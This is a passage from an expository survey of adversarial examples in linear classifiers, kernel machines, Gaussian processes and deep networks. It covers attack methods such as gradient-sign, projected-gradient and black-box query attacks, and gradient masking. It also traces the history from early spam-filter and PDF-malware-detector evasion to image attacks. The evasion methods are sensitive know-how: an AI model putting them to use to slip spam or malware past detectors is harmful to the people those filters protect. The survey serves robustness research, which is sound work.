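# Adversarial examples in linear models, kernel machines, Gaussian processes and deep networks

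## What an adversarial example is and how the four kinds of model classify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although the model classified the original correctly. In the standard illustration, an attacker changes the pixel values of an image by amounts that a person would not notice, and the classifier assigns the image to a different class. Most research on the subject concerns deep neural networks, but linear classifiers, kernel machines and Gaussian processes have adversarial examples too. These simpler models help explain the failure. Since a model with a single layer of weights can fail in this way, depth is not necessary for the failure, and the simpler mathematics sometimes lets researchers prove what they can only estimate by experiment in a deep network.

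### Measuring a small change

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers, and computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. (With two classes a single score is enough, and its sign gives the class.) Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, define an adversarial perturbation at $x$ as a vector $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

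$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \neq \arg\max_i f_i(x).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm, which measures the size of a change. The definition also covers a change from a wrong answer to a right one, but this report uses the term only where the model classified the original $x$ correctly, so that a changed prediction is an error.

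The budget also has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make this condition explicit in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn a picture of a 3 into a real picture of an 8, and a model that then answers "8" is correct.

The literature mostly uses three norms to measure the size of a change to an input. A grey-scale image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 by 28 pixels, so the model receives it as a vector of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The $L_0$ norm, which is called a norm although it is not strictly one, counts how many pixels changed. The Euclidean or $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max or $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ in this norm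 lets the attacker alter all 784 pixels at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$.

| Change to the image | $L_0$ | Euclidean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 8/255 | 784 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| 100 pixels by 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One pixel from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing each of a hundred pixels by a small amount has the same Euclidean norm as changing one pixel by ten times that amount, but the second change has a max norm ten times larger. In 784 dimensions, a max-norm budget of $\varepsilon$ allows a Euclidean norm of up to $28\varepsilon$. The factor of 28 is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the image. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three norms and do not choose a best one, since none of them matches human perception of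 similarity.

There are two ways to turn the definition into a number. Robust accuracy fixes the budget and asks how many inputs survive. If $y$ is the true label,

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = 1 - \Pr\{\exists\,\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\ \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \neq y\}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, robust accuracy is clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed test inputs. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so in practice robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. The other number, $\hat\varepsilon(f,x)$, is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model at a fixed input $x$. Yadav and colleagues estimate it by bisection. They run an attack, lower the budget if the attack succeeds or raise it if the attack fails, and repeat.

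Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs whose $\hat\varepsilon$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A single value can mislead, because the ranking of two models can change with $\varepsilon$. Suppose that fooling model A takes a change of 0.02 on half of the test inputs and 0.3 on the other half, while fooling model B takes a change of 0.1 on every input. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, A has a robust accuracy of 50% and B has 100%. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A still has 50% and B has 0%.

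### Linear models and kernel machines

A linear classifier computes a score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$. Training chooses the offset $b$ and the weights $w$, one for each input coordinate. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that passes this score through $1/(1+e^{-f})$ to get a probability. The boundary between two classes is flat, and the gradient of the score with respect to the input is $w$ at every point.

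A kernel machine replaces the weights on coordinates with weights on training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i).$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar the new input is to the training input $x_i$, and the coefficient $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly, and in which direction, that training point counts. Two kernels recur throughout the literature, the Gaussian and the Laplacian:

$$K_{\text{Gauss}}(x,z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right), \qquad K_{\text{Lap}}(x,z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|}{\ell}\right).$$

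The length scale $\ell$ is the distance over which two inputs count as similar under the kernel. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at zero distance, where it has no derivative, and a heavier tail than the Gaussian, which is smooth everywhere. At a tenth of a length scale, the Gaussian has barely dropped, to 0.995, while the Laplacian is already at 0.905. At three length scales, the Gaussian is at 0.011 and the Laplacian at 0.050. Conventions differ between papers. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write the Gaussian kernel without the factor 2, so a length scale of 1 in the formula above is 1.41 in theirs.

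Training picks the coefficients by minimising a loss on the training data plus a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the common losses give three familiar methods:

- The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, gives the support vector machine (SVM). It is zero once a point lies on the right side with a margin of 1, and such a point then exerts no further pressure on the fit.
- The square loss, $(y - f(x))^2$, gives kernel ridge regression. It penalises a score of 3 for a positive example as much as a score of −1.
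- The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, gives kernel logistic regression. It shrinks as the score grows in the right direction but never reaches zero.

The norm in the penalty is the RKHS norm, after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that a kernel defines. For a kernel machine, $\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j)$. Its importance for adversarial examples comes from a one-line consequence of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For either of the kernels above,

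$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|\,\sqrt{2 - 2K(x,x')}.$$

A function with a small norm varies slowly with respect to the kernel's measure of distance, so it must give nearly the same score to two inputs that are nearly identical by that measure.

The penalty also explains why the solution is a sum over training points. Any part of $f$ that is orthogonal to all the functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$ increases the norm without changing the predictions at the training points, so the minimiser has no such part. This result is the representer theorem.

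For the square loss, the coefficients solve a linear system, $(\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)\alpha = y$, where $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of kernel values between training points. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, including noisy ones.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a different question. Instead of looking for one good function, it puts a probability distribution over functions, such that the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel supplies the covariance: if $K(x,x')$ is large, the function probably takes similar values at $x$ and $x'$. Observing training labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then narrows the distribution. With a prior mean of zero, the updated mean and variance at a new input are

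$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad v(x) = K(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training points.

For example, with a single training point of label 1, noise variance 0.1 and a Gaussian kernel, the mean is 0.91 and the variance is 0.09 at the training point. One length scale away, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.67. Three length scales away, the mean has fallen to 0.01 and the variance has returned to almost 1, its value before any data. The labels do not appear in the formula for $v(x)$, so with the kernel and noise level fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie.

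Kanagawa and colleagues define kernel ridge regression with the square loss averaged over the $n$ training points, which makes the linear system $(\mathbf{K} + n\lambda I)\alpha = y$. When $\lambda = \sigma^2/n$, the prediction exactly equals the Gaussian process mean at every input. If the loss is summed instead of averaged, as in Yadav and colleagues, the condition is $\lambda = \sigma^2$. A perturbation that pushes the ridge-regression score across zero therefore does the same to the Gaussian process mean, so the two models have the same adversarial examples with respect to the predicted class.

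The Gaussian process adds a variance, $v(x)$, which can also be interpreted in terms of kernel methods. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, away from the training points, $\sqrt{v(x)+\sigma^2}$ equals the largest error ridge regression can make at $x$ when the unknown function, noise included, has norm at most 1 in the corresponding space.

The identity holds for regression. People do use regression on ±1 labels as a classifier, but Gaussian process classification proper passes a hidden Gaussian process function through a link function to get a class probability between 0 and 1. The exact formulas above no longer apply, so practitioners use approximations. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) describes this method and uses the Laplace approximation.

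### Deep networks and their two wide limits

A deep network composes layers. In the notation of Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, it starts from $a^{(0)} = x$ and repeats

$$a^{(l)} = \max\!\big(0,\; W^{(l-1)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l-1)}\big),$$

with the maximum taken separately for each unit, before a last linear layer produces the scores. A classifier usually adds a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts all the matrices $W$ together, so the early layers change which aspects of the input the later layers respond to. This change is feature learning. A kernel machine with a fixed kernel has none of it: the notion of similarity stays put while training sets the coefficients.

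The gap between the two families closes in two special cases, both of which concern very wide networks.

The output of an untrained network with random weights is a suitably scaled sum of contributions from many hidden units. By the central limit theorem, this sum becomes Gaussian as the width grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process. The architecture and the distribution of the weights determine the kernel. A very wide random network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process prior, and Bayesian inference with such a network on a regression problem reduces to the formulas for $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ above.

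Training by gradient descent leads to another kernel. In a very wide network each weight needs to move only a tiny distance for the network as a whole to fit the data, so a linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$ stays accurate throughout:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients, and its kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training on the square loss then amounts to kernel regression with the NTK. Training to convergence interpolates the training labels, while stopping early behaves much like adding a ridge penalty. The trained network also keeps a term from its random starting function, which Hou and colleagues remove by building the network as the difference between two sub-networks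 with mirrored starting weights. Because the kernel never changes, the network learns no features in this limit. The weights of ordinary-sized networks can change a good deal during training, and how far NTK results carry over to them is an open question in each case.

### How an attack searches

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed data. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, within the budget, to raise the loss. For a linear score, the attacker can compute the best change directly. For kernel machines and networks, the loss rises and falls irregularly as the input changes, so the attacker has to search.

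The cheapest search takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

To a first approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by the sum over pixels of gradient times change. Under a max-norm budget, each pixel can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$, so this sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, however small its gradient. For two-class logistic regression, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. For curved models it is a guess, because the gradient may point in a different direction a short distance away.

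The method needs only a gradient, and kernel machines have one. For the Gaussian kernel, the derivative that Grosse and colleagues use gives

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i)\,(x_i - x),$$

so to raise the score one moves towards nearby training points with positive coefficients and away from those with negative ones.

Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient-sign step, computing a new gradient each time. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts at a random point within the budget and projects the result of each small step back into the allowed set. For the max norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. From 100,000 random starts around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured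 that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes from networks on two image collections, so it does not settle how well the search works on other models, such as a kernel machine with a very short length scale.

A defender can use the same search for adversarial training. In each round, the defender finds a damaging perturbation of the training inputs, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs instead of the clean ones.

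Both gradient methods are white-box attacks, which require access to the inside of the model. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs but can still estimate a gradient. Uesato and colleagues adapted a procedure with the unwieldy name of simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The attacker draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, queries the model at $x + cv$ and $x - cv$ for some small $c$, and computes

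$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+cv) - L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v.$$

One such estimate is very noisy because it derives 784 slopes from a single number. But the errors cancel on average, so the attacker averages over many random vectors, takes a step, projects, and repeats. This takes far more queries than computing a gradient, but it measures how the loss changes over a finite distance instead of at a single point.

An attacker can also craft an adversarial example against their own model and then try it on the target. If the target misclassifies it too, the example has transferred.

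### Why a failed attack proves nothing by itself

A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack may mean either that none exists within the budget or that the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but not too low. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves, and they found that this gap could be very large. One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% accuracy under its original evaluation to 0% under theirs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be wrong.

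When gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist, the usual cause is gradient masking, which means that the gradients are flat or misleading. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels, its output is constant except where a pixel crosses a rounding threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow, but a small change to the image can still move pixels across thresholds and change the predicted class.

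Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this general kind of masking in seven of nine defences from a single conference. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Their methods leave the defended model unchanged and repair only the search for adversarial examples. If the defence has a non-differentiable clean-up step such as rounding, they run the real step forwards but treat it as the identity when computing the gradient. If the defence is randomised, they average the gradient over many random draws.

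Gradient masking can occur even in a model that wasn't designed to resist attack. Every term in the gradient of a Gaussian kernel machine contains the factor $K(x,x_i)$, which is $e^{-18}$, less than two parts in a hundred million, when $x$ is six length scales from the training point $x_i$. If $x$ is that far from every training point, an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient will hardly move, whether or not a class boundary is nearby. Claims that kernel machines resist attack therefore deserve at least as much suspicion of gradient masking as similar claims about networks.

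Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not bring more successes.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs, which should be impossible, since such an attacker can replace the image altogether.

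Any of these signs is good reason to distrust a robustness figure, but their absence is weaker evidence than many papers assume. Athalye and colleagues themselves warned that the signs may not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the list as a conclusive test.

Only a proof can rule out adversarial examples. A certified bound guarantees that no perturbation up to a stated size can change a model's output by more than a stated amount. If that amount is too small to change the predicted class, the input has no adversarial example within that size. Carlini and Wagner point out that a proof gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the model, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. For a two-class linear model the two bounds are equal, because the worst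 perturbation has a formula. Certification is hard for deep networks, and Yadav and colleagues note that it is also difficult for kernel machines because their boundaries are non-convex.

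## The first demonstrations in each kind of model, 2004 to 2017

Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples in linear models and kernel machines before they did so in deep networks, and first attacked Gaussian processes later, in 2017. The usual account nevertheless starts with deep networks and places the failures of all the simpler models afterwards. For instance, the online notebook page *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018) ranks adversarial examples as the most interesting product of deep learning's return to favour, and its reading list begins with a paper from December 2013.

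### Linear spam filters, 2004 and 2005

A naive Bayes spam filter estimates how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate email, and scores a message by adding up the logarithms of these ratios:

$$f(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}.$$

The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. When $x_i$ indicates whether word $i$ is present, the filter is a linear classifier with one weight per word.

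In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked out the best attack on such a filter for a spammer who knows all its weights. Each change to a message lowers the score by a known amount and has a known cost, so the best attack is the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score below the threshold. In general, finding this set is a knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, though rounding the weights gives a fast approximation. If the spammer can only add words, and every word has the same cost, the best attack adds the words with the most negative weights first.

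They tested the attack on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. Without the attack, the filter missed 94 of them. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. It missed 477 when the limit was 200 added characters, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms. Since each word is one coordinate of the input, the limit of 20 added words is a perturbation budget of 20 in the $L_0$ norm.

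Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the attack by checking whether an incoming message could be disguised spam. It missed only 93 messages under the word-adding attack, but the spammer in that test still optimised against the old filter.

Real spammers do not usually know the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed only that the attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Their attacker starts with the spam message and a legitimate message that passes the filter, and treats the legitimate message as a heavily changed version of the spam. The attacker undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. When no single change can be undone, the attacker tries to replace two changes with one. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets past a linear classifier efficiently, with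 at most twice the minimum number of changes. They also proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect such a classifier's decision is NP-complete, but the attack works without learning everything about the classifier.

They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other using logistic regression (also called maximum entropy). With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for logistic regression. The median number of test messages was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for logistic regression. These medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of logistic regression runs in which the search never started. The worst naive Bayes case needed 723 changes.

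A spammer can spread the cost by finding one list of good words and adding it to many messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words it takes to get half of all blocked spam through:

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing public word frequencies, with no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| By finding any good words with test messages | 59 | 20 |
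| By finding the best words with test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding words drawn at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing this. The choice of words mattered, and the same contrast between chosen and random changes also appears in images.

The logistic regression filter was the more accurate of the two and missed 31% fewer spam messages at the same rate of false alarms, but it was also easier to fool with test messages because it gave large weights to more words. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words.

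### Support vector machines and a small neural network, September 2013

By 2010, researchers knew that linear classifiers were vulnerable, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this robustness to the kernel's nonlinear transformation. Biggio and Roli (2017) quote this example in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, but object that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one.

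The obvious remedy was to follow the gradient of the model under attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, did this in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), a paper for a conference in Prague that September. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in 2017, so sorting the literature by preprint date places it four years too late.

Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input $x^0$, the attacker lowers $g$ by a form of projected gradient descent, staying within a distance $d_{\max}$ of $x^0$. Biggio and colleagues pushed the score as low as they could within that distance instead of stopping at the class boundary, because a defender could catch inputs that barely cross the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

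Plain descent on $g$ has two weaknesses. It can come to rest on flat ground where the score is still positive. It can also wander into a region with no training data, where nothing in training has pinned down the score. This second problem is worse for an attacker who has only a home-made copy of the target, since the copy and the target may disagree there. Biggio and colleagues therefore minimised

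$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{legitimate}} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

where the sum runs over $n$ known legitimate examples, $k$ is a kernel and $h$ its width. The added term estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around $x$, so it pulls the search towards places where the target has good reason to answer "legitimate". In exchange, the path is less direct and may use up more of the budget.

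To show the effect, they trained an SVM to tell 3s from 7s on 100 MNIST images and attacked a 3. They limited the total change in grey levels to 5,000, about as much as turning 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the density term, the SVM soon classified the image as a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. With the term, the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The second result is less clearly an adversarial example, since a person might also hesitate over the right answer.

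The 2013 paper and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) both give the target for these digits as an SVM with a linear kernel. Biggio and Roli later mistakenly described the digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms. The 2013 paper's evidence on nonlinear models comes entirely from PDF files.

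For that experiment, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs and represented each file by how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in it. Deleting an object can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

- **Linear SVM.** Five to ten added keywords got almost every malicious file through, whatever the strength of regularisation. The gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized".
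- **SVM with a Gaussian kernel.** This model held out better than the linear one but also gave way as the budget grew. For one setting of the kernel width, the density term made the attack much more successful.
- **Neural network with one hidden layer.** Plain gradient descent mostly failed. The density term changed the picture, and many more files got through.

The network had seemed by far the most robust of the three. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of its score, where gradient descent stops almost immediately. This is gradient masking, which they described five years before Athalye and colleagues catalogued it in defended networks.

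They also attacked the classifiers without access to the trained models. They trained a substitute of the same type on 100 other files, labelled with the target classifier's outputs, and crafted the attack against the substitute. Without the density term, the success rate was only slightly lower than with full access.

### Images with barely visible changes, December 2013

Three months after the Prague conference, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the closest image that a network would assign to a chosen wrong class $l$:

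$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixels within their legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for class $l$, using a standard optimiser (L-BFGS) that respects the pixel limits. They varied the weight to find a small perturbation that still produced the wrong class. This method finds the smallest such perturbation when the loss is convex in the input, as it is for a linear softmax classifier, but for a deep network it gives only an upper bound on the smallest size.

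The best-known adversarial images were made for AlexNet, a convolutional network for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues made it label a school bus, a dog and other subjects as an ostrich. The average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 grey levels.

Their measurements on MNIST are more informative about the role of depth, because they include linear models. The table lists the distortion that brought each model's accuracy to zero. Weight decay penalizes large weights.

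| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear softmax, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 |

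The weakly regularised linear model's distortion of 0.062 falls between those of the two sigmoid networks and corresponds to a Euclidean norm of 28 × 0.062, or about 1.7. The linear model with very strong weight decay needed more than twice as much distortion to fool as either sigmoid network, but it misclassified a fifth of the unperturbed test images. Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

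Szegedy and colleagues presented their main result as a fact about deep networks, for which, they wrote, "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold". The assumption is that a small enough change to an input does not change the predicted class. This explanation fits their own table poorly, because a linear score is about as smooth as a function can be, yet the linear model failed at nearly the same distortion as the networks. They also did not test a kernel machine with a nonlinear kernel, although Biggio and colleagues had already got malicious files past one.

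The tentative explanation that Szegedy and colleagues gave does not fit a linear softmax classifier. They suggested that adversarial examples fill tiny, improbable "pockets" that lie close to almost every input, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. A linear softmax classifier has no such pockets because it assigns each class a single convex region with flat sides, and an adversarial example lies on the wrong side of one of them. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a rival explanation based on linearity.

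In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues made an early attempt to guarantee robustness by bounding how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input. Small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but theirs ranged from 2.75 to 11. The product over the eight layers is about 800,000, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice.

### Errors that models share

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the adversarial examples made for each MNIST model on all the others. In the table below, each row is the model they attacked, each column is a model they tested, and the entries are error rates in per cent.

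| Images made for | Distortion | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | Network 100 | Network 200 | Auto-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (clean) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Linear, weak | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium | 0.10 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
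| Network 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Network 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The clean row is needed to judge transfer, because the linear models make many mistakes without any attack. The strongly regularised linear model misclassifies 21% of clean images, so its error rates of 21% to 25% on the images made for the two sigmoid networks and the autoencoder are little evidence of transfer.

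Adversarial images can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Images made for the smaller sigmoid network raised the weakly regularised linear model's error from 6.7% to 28.9%, while images made for that linear model raised the network's error only from 0% to 2%. The two sets of images have almost the same distortion, so distortion does not explain the difference. Images made for the other linear models did fool the networks. At a distortion of 0.10, those made for the medium linear model fooled the sigmoid networks on 36% and 27% of inputs, while random noise of the same size fooled them on none. But the table's rows differ in both regularisation and distortion, so they do not show which made these images transfer better.

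A second experiment tested whether the shared errors come from shared training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each half. When they altered test images to fool one network, the other misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they increased the size of the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.10, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused under 3%. Networks trained on different images can therefore have weaknesses in common, though the smallest alterations that fool one seldom fool the other.

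### Gaussian processes, 2017

Adversarial examples for Gaussian processes came more than three years after those for the other models. *Killing four birds with one Gaussian process* (2018) cites a study of adversarial examples in hybrids of Gaussian processes and deep networks, which it dates to July 2017. Grosse and colleagues followed in November with attacks on standalone Gaussian process classifiers. No technical obstacle explains the delay, since Biggio and colleagues had pointed out in 2013 that their method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, which includes Gaussian process classifiers. Interest in whether the model's variance could signal an attack seems a likelier motive for the later work than doubt that the attacks would succeed.

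### Who discovered adversarial examples?

Biggio and Roli argue that the field began before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which they date to 2014. Both co-wrote the Prague paper, so they have a stake in the claim, but the chronology supports them. They trace the attacks on linear classifiers to Dalvi and colleagues and to Lowd and Meek. They complain that researchers on deep networks later rediscovered methods that security researchers already had, such as iterative attacks with projected gradients and attacks through a substitute model. They also note that Dalvi and colleagues had retrained a classifier on simulated attacks in 2004, which is close to adversarial training.

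The two 2013 papers have been described as parallel discoveries with different aims. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could evade a detector, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a network had learned. Szegedy and colleagues expected that changing the network's answer would require visible changes to the object or the background, and they were surprised by how small the changes were.

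There is also a good case that the Szegedy paper contributed something new. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) made it runner-up for the test of time award (AIhub, *Congratulations to the ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners*, 2024). In its citation, ICLR stressed the "almost imperceptible" changes and credited the paper with helping to spawn research on attacks and defences. A network that takes a bus for an ostrich, when the altered picture looks identical to the original, calls for an explanation in a way that a spammer disguising an advertisement with extra words does not. The transfer results were also partly new. Biggio and colleagues had shown transfer between two models of the same type, while Szegedy and colleagues showed it between different architectures, and between linear models and networks.

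Much of the dispute is over whether an evasive spam email is an adversarial example. It meets the definition in the previous section because the filter classified the original correctly, the spammer changed a limited number of words on purpose, and the message is still spam. Biggio and Roli treat "evasion" and "adversarial examples" as two names for one thing, and a keynote from Biggio's group (sAIfer Lab, 2025) still lists them together. Biggio and Roli also reject the idea that the change should be as small as possible. They argue that an attacker wants a confident error within a limit on the size of the change, and that several defences that withstood minimal changes failed against attacks that sought confident errors.

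If the term covers only changes that a person can't see, it excludes the emails, since a reader would notice 20 stray words, and the PDF files. The history then begins in December 2013, but deep networks still do not come first, because Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial images for linear classifiers in the same paper. The narrower definition matters only for kernel machines with nonlinear kernels, since neither of the 2013 papers includes an adversarial image for such a machine.

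## Exact calculations for linear models, and the claim that deep networks are too linear

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail for much the same reason as linear models. Their proposal is a conjecture, unlike the theorems for linear models, and later work supports only part of it.

### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Take a score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and a label $y = \pm 1$. The product $y f(x)$ is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta = \sum_j w_j\delta_j$. Under a max-norm budget, the worst perturbation is the gradient-sign step, which for a linear score is $\delta_j = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. Coordinate $j$ then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and adding these up gives

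$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta) = y f(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the $L_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

Under a Euclidean budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in score to $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and a perturbation parallel to $w$ reaches this limit. The attacker therefore needs a change of size

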